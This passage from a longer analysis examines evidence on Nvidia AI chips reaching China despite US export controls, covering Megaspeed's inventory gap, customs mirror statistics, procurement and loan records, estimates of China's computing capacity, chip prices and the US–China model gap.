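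Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's figures for the two largest terms in the formula. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to some 86,000. The opening stock was zero because the company was new, and there is no public figure for legitimate onward sales, so the simplest assumption is none:

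0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

The gap is 37% of the chips Megaspeed imported. The import figure of 136,000 comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, which may contain errors, but they would have to overstate deliveries by 58% to explain the whole gap. Since 136,000 is a minimum, the gap could also be larger.

An analyst should calculate a separate gap for each chip model, because a surplus of one can hide a shortage of another. Crypto News Navigator, summarising the same customs data, says that more than half the imports were Blackwell chips, which would be over 68,000, but that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells on their visits. If they saw 5,000, the Blackwell gap is over 63,000, which is more than the total gap for all chips. That would mean Nvidia catalogued at least 13,000 more older chips than customs recorded. Either the customs data missed some deliveries,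 or the visits and the catalogue date from different times.

### Innocent and guilty explanations

A gap does not show where the chips went. Several explanations fit Megaspeed's, and a different record would settle each one.

| Explanation | Did anyone break the rules? | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips arrived after Nvidia's count | No | Dates of the count and of each delivery |
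| Chips sat in boxes at places Nvidia did not visit | No | A visit to those places |
| Customs data counted chips twice as they moved between Malaysia and Indonesia | No | Serial numbers for each shipment |
| Megaspeed sold chips to a buyer allowed to have them | No | Sales contracts and the buyer's own stock |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China, directly or through a broker | Yes | The same serial numbers in a Chinese record |
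| Someone else diverted the chips without Megaspeed's knowledge | Yes, but not Megaspeed | Shipping records and the site's access logs |

There is some evidence that chips sit in boxes before they are installed. US officials found controlled chips still boxed in a Malaysian data centre, according to an October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate in December 2026 that customers often leave servers in boxes for weeks or months. But 50,000 chips would fill about 6,250 eight-chip servers, or almost 700 of the largest racks, which weigh around a tonne and a half each. A company that still had that many chips could show them to a visitor.

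Huang testified that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections and had seemed unwilling to let its staff look in every box. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the month before, so the request may also have prompted the listing.

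Nvidia's public statements did not reflect any of this. In December 2025, six months after the listing, a spokesperson said that Nvidia's visits had "confirmed the GPUs are where they are supposed to be", in a statement added to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company accused of smuggling banned AI GPUs* (2025). On 29 October 2026, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's deployed chips, but even a complete count of deployed chips can miss those still in boxes. Huang then told House investigators on 1 December that he did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, but he gave the Senate the reason two days later.

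In the same testimony, Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and that it was still investigating. He is hardly a neutral witness, since he had lost his job for 11 days in November over his affair with Alice Huang, but his statement may be accurate. An inspector who cannot see all the stock can neither prove diversion nor rule it out. A company's refusal to open boxes should count against it, even if it is not proof.

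Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) reports that Megaspeed also says it cooperated with BIS inspections and hired a US law firm to count its chips. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a risk of diversion, and the Justice Department is running a criminal investigation. Nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed by early December.

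The no-sale list also did not stop all deliveries. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, according to CNA's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*. The subsidiary's suppliers included a unit of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. An analyst who counted only Nvidia's own sales would therefore underestimate how much hardware was received.

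### Comparing two countries' customs figures

The same accounting works for a whole country. If Malaysia imports more AI servers than it exports, the difference should be in Malaysian data centres. Every international sale should appear in two governments' customs figures, as an export in one and an import in the other, and mirror trade statistics compare the two.

Suppose Malaysia reports exporting $10 million worth of servers to China in a month, while China reports importing $60 million worth from Malaysia. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, which export figures leave out, so China's number should be a little higher, perhaps $11 million. One possible explanation for the other $49 million is that exporters hid the shipments from Malaysian customs while the Chinese importers declared them. This is plausible for AI chips because Chinese law does not forbid the trade, so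 importers have less reason to lie than exporters do.

Export and import records can mismatch for many harmless reasons. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Exporters often do not know the final destination, so they name the first port. China, like many countries, records imports by where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia may show up in Chinese statistics as an import from Taiwan. Hubs such as Hong Kong and Singapore, where traders re-export much of what arrives, produce large mismatches even when nobody is cheating.

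The method also misses shipments that smugglers misdeclare in the same way at both ends. If chips are declared as cheap adapters when they leave one country and when they enter the next, the two sets of statistics match. The smuggling network that investigators shut down in Texas had allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from its shipments, according to GZERO Media.

Governments classify goods under shared customs codes, none of which is specific to AI chips. When computer shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia surged in 2025, Tom's Hardware warned that the codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

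Dividing the value of imports by their quantity can reveal AI servers in customs data if there are enough of them. For example, if a country imports 500,000 ordinary computers a month at $500 each, adding 1,000 AI servers at $264,000 each to the same customs category would raise the average price from $500 to about $1,026, an obvious change. Adding 42 servers would raise it to about $522, which could be ordinary variation.

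The surge in chip shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia shows how hard import totals are to interpret. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese government data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, 42% of it in April. The figures started a debate about whether Malaysia was passing chips on to China. But buyers also had a reason to hurry, because companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May, and Malaysia was building data centres quickly. Taiwan's figures cover only shipments to Malaysia, so testing for re-export would also require Malaysia's own export figures and a count of the chips in its data centres.

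### What trade data showed about Russia

Economists have used these methods most heavily on Russia. The United States and its allies restricted Russia's access to Western electronics after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics that spring, so researchers reconstructed its imports from its trading partners' export figures and from commercial copies of Russian customs declarations.

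Russia's imports of the kinds of components found in its weapons fell less than the sanctioning governments had hoped. The KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated in January 2024 that Russia had imported about $8.8 billion of these "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% below the level before the sanctions. Much of this trade had moved to sellers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, although Western companies still owned many of the brands.

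A mirror comparison revealed some of the rerouting. In May 2023 the Financial Times examined about $2 billion of controlled goods that European Union countries had recorded as exports to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. Only about half appeared to have arrived. The newspaper called the rest "ghost trade". The statistics don't show where the missing goods went, but Russia was the most likely destination because trucks bound for Central Asia can cross its territory and unload there.

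The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by almost 90% between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 9% for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere. Import values therefore overstate the quantity of goods Russia received. If prices double while spending falls by 10%, the quantity falls by 55%, but an analyst who looked only at dollar values would wrongly conclude that the controls had nearly failed.

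Customs data are harder to use for tracing AI chips than they were in the Russian studies. Western governments had agreed on a short list of customs codes for the components they cared most about in the Russian case, and trade in those codes was worth billions of dollars and involved thousands of companies. AI servers share a code with ordinary computers, and even a few hundred of them can matter.

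### Single shipments

Totals can hide a shipment that would stand out on its own. Commercial services such as ImportGenius and Big Trade Data sell records of individual shipments, which include the company names, a description of the goods and their declared value.

In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", which are frames for storage server parts, but used the code for computing servers. The declared price was $264,108 a unit. That is far too much for a frame but about right for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which reports on Bloomberg's investigation. At that price, the shipment held about 42 units, or some 330 chips if each unit had eight. The mismatch is strong evidence that the description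 was false, but weaker evidence of which chips were inside.

In September 2026, C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS 2026). The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server.

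At $25,000 a chip, $13.4 million would buy about 540 chips, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips reaching China in 2024 and 2025. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the problem, and it is surely right. Its list is useful for identifying routes and companies, but it can't be scaled up into a total because nobody knows what share of smuggled shipments are described accurately enough to find this way.

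### Chinese tenders and contracts

Chinese universities, ministries and military units publish records of many of their purchases, and American researchers read these records. C4ADS found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Sellers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and most of the sellers were regional companies with no established permission to sell Nvidia's products.

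Purchasing records prove different things at different stages of a purchase. A tender invites suppliers to bid, an award names the winner, and only a delivery or acceptance record shows that anything arrived. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) distinguishes an awarded contract, under which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, was to get four A100s, from a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s that had no winner yet.

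Planned chip purchases can far exceed deliveries. In July 2025 Bloomberg found investment approvals, tenders and company filings for data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai that were meant to house about 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s. US officials thought at the time that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), and people who knew the black market doubted that it could supply so many. Counting the planned chips as deliveries would have given a total more than four times the official estimate. The officials later raised their estimate to more than 115,000, but its similarity to the planned total is a coincidence.

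Military procurement records also require careful reading. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 procurement records from the Chinese military and government for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. He traced 374 companies in the supply network and found that sellers often hid American chips inside "domestic" Chinese servers. About 500 of the records show military units seeking Nvidia hardware, according to a New York Times report cited by Tom's Hardware.

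But those records run from 2019 to 2025, so some predate the chip controls, and a record of someone seeking a chip doesn't show that they got it. The stronger finding is that Nvidia's restricted models kept appearing after each round of new rules. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages without stopping military access. That seems fair, but we can't tell from the records how much more the military would have bought without the controls.

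### Why the model and the date matter

Research papers and company announcements often name the chips used to train a model, which is better evidence than a tender that an organisation has the chips. In December 2026 CNBC reported that Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, had used 16 Nvidia A800s to train an image-analysis model. CNBC linked the company's satellites to Iranian surveillance of American military bases, and a senator asked Huang about the report at his hearing.

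The 16 chips may have been legal, because Nvidia could sell the A800 in China until November 2023. Nvidia told CNBC it had not sold any A800s since 2023, and it is unclear when Chang Guang's were bought, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The case is good evidence that a company with military significance trains models on American chips, but almost no evidence of smuggling.

How much a chip's presence in China proves depends on the model:

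| Chip | Licence needed for China since | What its presence suggests without a purchase date |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | Little, because Nvidia sold it in China for years before |
| H100 | October 2022 | A likely violation, because Nvidia had barely begun shipping it |
| A800, H800 | November 2023 | Little, because both were legal for about a year |
| H20 | April 2025 | Little, because it was legal before and licensed from August 2025 |
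| H200 | Its launch | A likely violation before 2026; since then it may be licensed |
| Blackwell | Its launch | A likely violation, because Washington presumes denial |

Chips bought under a recent contract may have entered China years earlier, because resale inside China is legal. WireScreen found that Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026. The A100s could have been in a Chinese warehouse since 2021, but that explanation is much less plausible for the H100s.

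### Chips as collateral

Chinese companies that borrow against their servers must describe them to lenders, and a central-bank registry records the loans. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) examined dozens of the registry's filings. Companies linked to Alice Huang had listed up to 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million, much of it at one large data centre in Shanghai, the Yangtze River Delta project.

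Reuters could not establish from the filings whether the servers contained banned chips, or when or how the equipment entered China. One entry describes 128 servers with eight processors each and a total computing power of "989 PFLOPs", meaning 989 million billion calculations a second. Dividing the H100's TPP of 15,832 by 16 bits gives 989 thousand billion 16-bit calculations a second, so the entry matches a thousand H100s almost exactly. However, the H200 and the H800 have the same rating, and the H800 was legal to export to China until November 2023. The filing dates from 2024, but the chips could have arrived earlier.

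A serial number removes much of this doubt. In November 2026 Bloomberg found one in a filing by Shanghai Shuoyao, which had pledged a server rack at the same site for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that the rack was a Gigabyte GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 Blackwell chips. Those chips have never been legal to ship to China without a licence.

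Gigabyte at first declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. On 30 November, three days after the story appeared, it said it had shipped the machine to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 and did not know how it had reached Shanghai. *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (NewsBricks, 2026) reports that the buyer is not one of the seven companies Washington had just blacklisted. On the evidence so far, the rack does not account for any of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, although it stood in a data centre with ties to Alice Huang. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the same project and described it as its largest data centre, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware there.

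Earlier filings point to another seller. They show that a unit of a company founded by Alice Huang pledged 193 servers in Shanghai. ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР*, drawing on Bloomberg's work, reports that 22 of them were Dell machines with H800s that Dell had sold to Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company. Singapore has charged Aperia companies with fraud over false statements about who would use the servers they bought.

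These filings cover only equipment that someone borrowed against, so they give a minimum for one site. The borrowers also chose which details to include. Shanghai Kezhan, the recipient of the "storage chassis", listed 32 servers with H200s but gave no serial numbers for reporters to trace.

### Records that only governments and companies hold

Outsiders found the Shanghai rack, but they needed Gigabyte to tell them which country it came from. Server makers know which customer received each serial number, and Nvidia knows which chips it sold to each server maker. Combining the two lists would show who first bought any chip that turned up in China. Governments can demand such lists, as Commerce did when it asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed. But Gigabyte said on 30 November that neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

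BIS also has licence files and the declarations that exporters make when goods leave the United States. The Inspector General's audit of checks on Russia found that BIS staff search these records by hand. Most AI servers leave from Taiwan, however, so the customs records of Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore matter more. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to make sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025). Such a log would provide the figures for receipts and shipments needed to calculate a national inventory gap. Outside analysts are limited to what commercial data services can obtain.

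A company's absence from the Entity List is also poor evidence that officials do not suspect it. The investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, but the United States blacklisted the company only two years later, after the affair had made it famous. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

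## Measuring what the controls still deny China

Shipping records, tenders and loan filings can show that restricted chips reached China, but not how much difference those chips made. To judge that, an analyst has to add up all the computing capacity that Chinese companies can use and compare it with what they would have had without the controls.

### A balance of China's computing capacity

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published a source-by-source balance, which runs roughly to the end of 2025.

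| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most reliable figure, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Nvidia's H20 makes up about half of these imports. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because an H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. Counting each H20 as a full H100 for that work would raise legal imports to 1.7 million H100e and make them the largest source in the table.

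ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China come to about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, which it describes as roughly a third of China's total, implies about two million. The agreement between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, and half as much if it refers to 8-bit.

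A second ChinaTalk article also arrived at 2.8 million, starting from workloads instead of chips. Its writer estimated that running China's AI services keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If those chips work 55% of the time, 431,000 are needed, and training adds another 128,000. The writer then divided the total, about 558,000, by 20%, the assumed share of all China's chips that are working at any moment. A share of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The two writers say they did not compare their work until they had finished, but the match depends on a utilisation rate that nobody has measured.

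Counting only the Chinese clusters that researchers can verify gives a much lower total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such counts as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

### Licensed chips, from approval to delivery

Counting licensed chips can overstate how many China has received, as the H200 shows. Washington had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies by May 2026. Nvidia had built about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing's approval, according to the Institute for Progress. The first shipments came to light only in August, and Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

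By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by then.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the stored chips as sales, or the two people who gave Reuters the number may have been wrong.

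Estimates of China's capacity should count the 40,000 chips that arrived, but the 900,000 that officials approved are the right measure of whether Washington has loosened its controls.

Chips that need no licence can matter more than either. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the rules. Their combined list price was above $35 billion. If each card had the H20's rating, the order would add about 450,000 H100e. The cards may not all be delivered, though, and Beijing could block these too.

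### Domestic chips with foreign parts

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's domestic row. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, comes next with about 70,000, and eight smaller designers share the rest.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It converts the 2026 output to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. The estimate comes from working out how many chips each supply of memory could support:

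| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung memory, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

A 910C provides about 0.77 H100e, and either version of the 950 provides about half an H100e. The chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory therefore provide about 370,000 H100e, more than 40% of the year's output. Much of China's "domestic" production depends on foreign goods obtained earlier, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

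Some of the processors are foreign too. A teardown found that the 910C contained parts made by TSMC in Taiwan. Chinese designers have obtained such parts through intermediaries, and also through a rule that let foreign factories certify chips themselves without a licence. BIS closed that second route in November 2026. The Ascend totals already include these chips, so an analyst who lists them in a separate row has to subtract them from the domestic row.

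The conversion to H100e is another weak point. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* puts the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. They probably disagree because the 950 does two petaflops at 4-bit precision but only one at 8-bit, where an H100 does about two. Comparing Huawei's 4-bit figure with Nvidia's 8-bit figure makes the chips look equal. Rating every 950 as one H100e would raise Huawei's 2026 output from 880,000 to about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks the chip's real performance is lower than even its own rating because Huawei's software is less mature.

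This uncertainty could come to matter in law. The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) recommends the SCALE Act, a bill that would set limits on chip exports according to China's own production capacity. If it passed, officials would need an agreed figure for that capacity.

Satellite images offer a partial check. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment, then its computing capacity from that power and the efficiency of its chips. *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses this method to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100e. That is about 12% of the Ascend capacity in ChinaTalk's balance. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), it is only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

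### Rented capacity

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set upper and lower limits on the rental figure. About 20 million H100e of American AI chips were on the market by the end of 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers lowers that to nine million. This upper limit is a poor guide to how much China rents because it includes everything that customers in the rest of the world rent. King's lower limit, based on reported deals, is 670,000, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

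In April, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's capacity. In November, after BIS issued the remote-access rule, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put them at about a fifth. Renting had probably not declined, since the November estimate for rented chips that can train the most advanced models, roughly 1.2 million H100e, was higher than the April estimate for all rented chips. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about six million, more than twice the April estimate. Known additions in 2026 are far too small to explain that increase, so the two estimates must use different methods, and the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

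ChinaTalk also changed its view of how useful rented chips are. In April it thought slow connections would probably keep Chinese companies from using them for large training runs. By November it described them as the chips Chinese labs use for their most advanced work, and they make up a third of the capacity suited to that work.

### Why the smuggled share can mislead

A post in The Substrate forecast that China would acquire computing capacity equivalent to 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. Converted by TPP, that is about 1.1 million H100e. Licensed H200s would supply about 60% of the total, domestic chips about 25%, smuggled chips about 10%, and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally through proxies about 5%.

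| Channel | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Later evidence (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 650,000 | 40,000 delivered by November |
| Domestic chips | 270,000 | 880,000 from Huawei alone |
| Smuggled chips | 110,000 | 470,000, on a rough estimate |
| Ascends made abroad | 55,000 | Included in Huawei's total |

The 470,000 figure is based on the Institute for Progress forecast of 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026, assuming they are as powerful, on average, as those in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. It is no more reliable than that forecast, which is simply a percentage of planned production.

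On the later evidence, the smuggled share is about 11% if the forecast's 110,000 smuggled H100e is right and 34% if 470,000 is right. In the first case, the original 10% would be nearly correct even though the forecast was far off on the two largest channels.

Now suppose that Beijing had admitted all 900,000 of the chips that Washington approved, and that smugglers had still brought in 470,000 H100e. The smuggled share would fall from 34% to 21%, while China's total for the year would rise by more than 60%. A rise in Huawei's output would push the share down in the same way. An official who reported only the share could present either change as progress against smuggling. (Smuggling itself might well fall too, because buyers who can get a legal H200 have less need of an illegal one.)

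The smuggled share of China's chips also depends on whether it covers one year's acquisitions or everything China has. The Institute for Progress puts smuggled chips at a fifth of China's supply, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. That figure includes chips from earlier years, so it does not contradict The Substrate's 10%.

### A world without controls

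The controls deny China the difference between the AI chips it has and the chips it would have had without the controls. Nobody can observe how many it would have had, so analysts have to estimate that number from assumptions about how many chips China would have bought and how many it would have made itself.

A simple estimate starts with the 20 million H100e of American chips sold by the end of 2025. On ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies already use about 1.9 million of these, or just under 10%, which they bought, smuggled or rented. Suppose that without controls they would have had some larger share, and that China would have made half as many chips of its own.

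| Share of American chips China would have used | China's total without controls (H100e) | Amount the controls denied (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 million | None |
| 20% | 4.5 million | 1.6 million (36%) |
| 30% | 6.5 million | 3.6 million (56%) |

The answer depends almost entirely on China's assumed share, which can be estimated from spending. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. China's share of the combined total is 12%, and if the calculation uses that figure, the controls appear to have denied China almost nothing.

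This is surely too low, because companies that cannot buy the chips they want spend less, so actual spending already reflects the controls. The $35 billion order that three of those four companies placed for weaker graphics cards suggests that they would spend much more if they could buy Blackwells. The calculation also treats all H100e alike, although the controls have pushed China towards older and weaker chips that are harder to combine into large training clusters.

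Beijing's own policy further complicates the comparison. If Beijing is keeping H200s out in reaction to the controls, China would have had far more Nvidia chips without the controls. If Beijing would have favoured domestic chips anyway, China would have caused part of the shortage that is attributed to the controls.

Forward-looking comparisons avoid some of these problems because the starting point is known. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million H200s would be more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. But the Council's calculation assumes that China would accept the chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares looser and stricter versions of future American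 policy, along with a middle path that Rhodium considers more likely. That helps with choosing a policy but can't show what the controls have achieved since 2022.

### Prices and shortages

If the controls are limiting supply, restricted chips should cost more in China than elsewhere. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. The server in the May 2025 shipment from Malaysia had a declared price of $264,000, so the premium is now very roughly 240%. In 2024, smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States.

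Washington now licenses H200s, and hundreds of thousands of them are waiting in Hong Kong, so the H200 premium mostly reflects Beijing's barrier rather than Washington's.

Blackwell prices are a better guide to the American controls. The same person said that Blackwell servers were on offer for more than 20 million yuan, about $3 million. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 costs roughly $40,000, so eight would cost about $320,000 outside China, excluding the rest of the server. The premium is therefore enormous if "server" means eight chips, as it usually does, but close to zero if the person meant a 72-chip rack. Asking prices can also be well above what buyers pay, and a surge in Chinese demand would raise the premium without any change in enforcement.

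Rental prices could respond sooner to the remote-access rule. If the rule works, renting a Blackwell chip should become cheaper in Malaysia, as Chinese customers leave, and more expensive in China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that the region already has excess capacity. But Malaysia is also building data centres quickly, which would lower rents there even if Chinese customers stayed. A fall in Malaysian rents would be more convincing evidence if rents rose in China at the same time.

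Chinese companies have been open about their shortages. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that its computing shortage could get worse over the next two years. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article by a writer who toured several leading Chinese labs, reached a similar conclusion.

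These statements deserve some weight, since executives do not usually like telling investors that products will be late. But blaming chips for a delay lets a company avoid blaming its own engineers, and a company that complains of a shortage may hope that Beijing will release some H200s. Some of the Chinese shortage would also exist without any controls, because American buyers are waiting for chips too. Nvidia reported a $500 billion backlog of orders in October 2025.

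Labs also have a reason to understate the computing they use. ChinaTalk raised DeepSeek's published figure for one training run by 50%, on the theory that Chinese labs report low numbers to look efficient and avoid scrutiny.

### The memory bottleneck

China's production of high-bandwidth memory is probably the best indicator of how fast the country can replace foreign chips. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable, the Hindustan Times reports.

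An analyst could watch that fraction. If it rose to 60%, the same factories would support three times as many chips, without smuggling or a change in American rules. Epoch AI expects the gap in usable memory between Nvidia and Huawei to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. By then, Huawei's weaker processor performance, which depends partly on the lithography machines China can obtain, will matter more.

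Huawei can also design around the shortage of fast memory. Its 950PR chip uses slower memory and specialises in reading a user's prompt, which needs less memory speed than writing the answer. Epoch AI expects Ascend shipments to nearly double in 2026, but that can happen while fast memory remains scarce. Counting Ascends alone would therefore overstate how much of the shortage Huawei has overcome.

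### The gap between American and Chinese models

On an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the best public American model recently scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Estimates of the gap in months vary. In September, Mozilla put openly available models three to six months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between one Chinese and one American model, and some reports now suggest that the gap could widen to nine.

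The Institute for Progress has tried to connect the gap to computing power. According to Heffernan, it estimates that a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so the actual lead is about 6.5 months.

Given this relationship, the model gap is a poor measure of erosion. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the lead grows evenly with each doubling, each one adds about 3.25 months. If the controls eroded so badly that China doubled its training compute relative to America's, the lead would shrink from 13 months to 9.75, or from 6.5 to about 4.9 after distillation. The change after distillation, about a month and a half, is smaller than the differences between the published estimates.

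Other factors affect the gap. More efficient training methods let a lab do more with the same chips. Artificial Analysis recently changed its index, and Chinese models are further behind on some of the new tests. Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation in October, weeks before the remote-access rule took effect, so either change could explain a wider gap in early 2027.

Comparing companies might help to separate the two causes. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while smaller labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai do not. If the rental rule is the cause, the smaller labs should fall behind these larger companies as well as American labs. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) has reportedly already delayed releases for lack of chips. The test would be imperfect, because small labs may also depend more on distillation.

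Popular impressions are even less reliable. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that evaluations have consistently found Chinese models behind over the past year, while commentators kept saying China was catching up. She attributes this partly to people mistaking ambitions for achievements.

### Do the controls slow China or speed up its industry?

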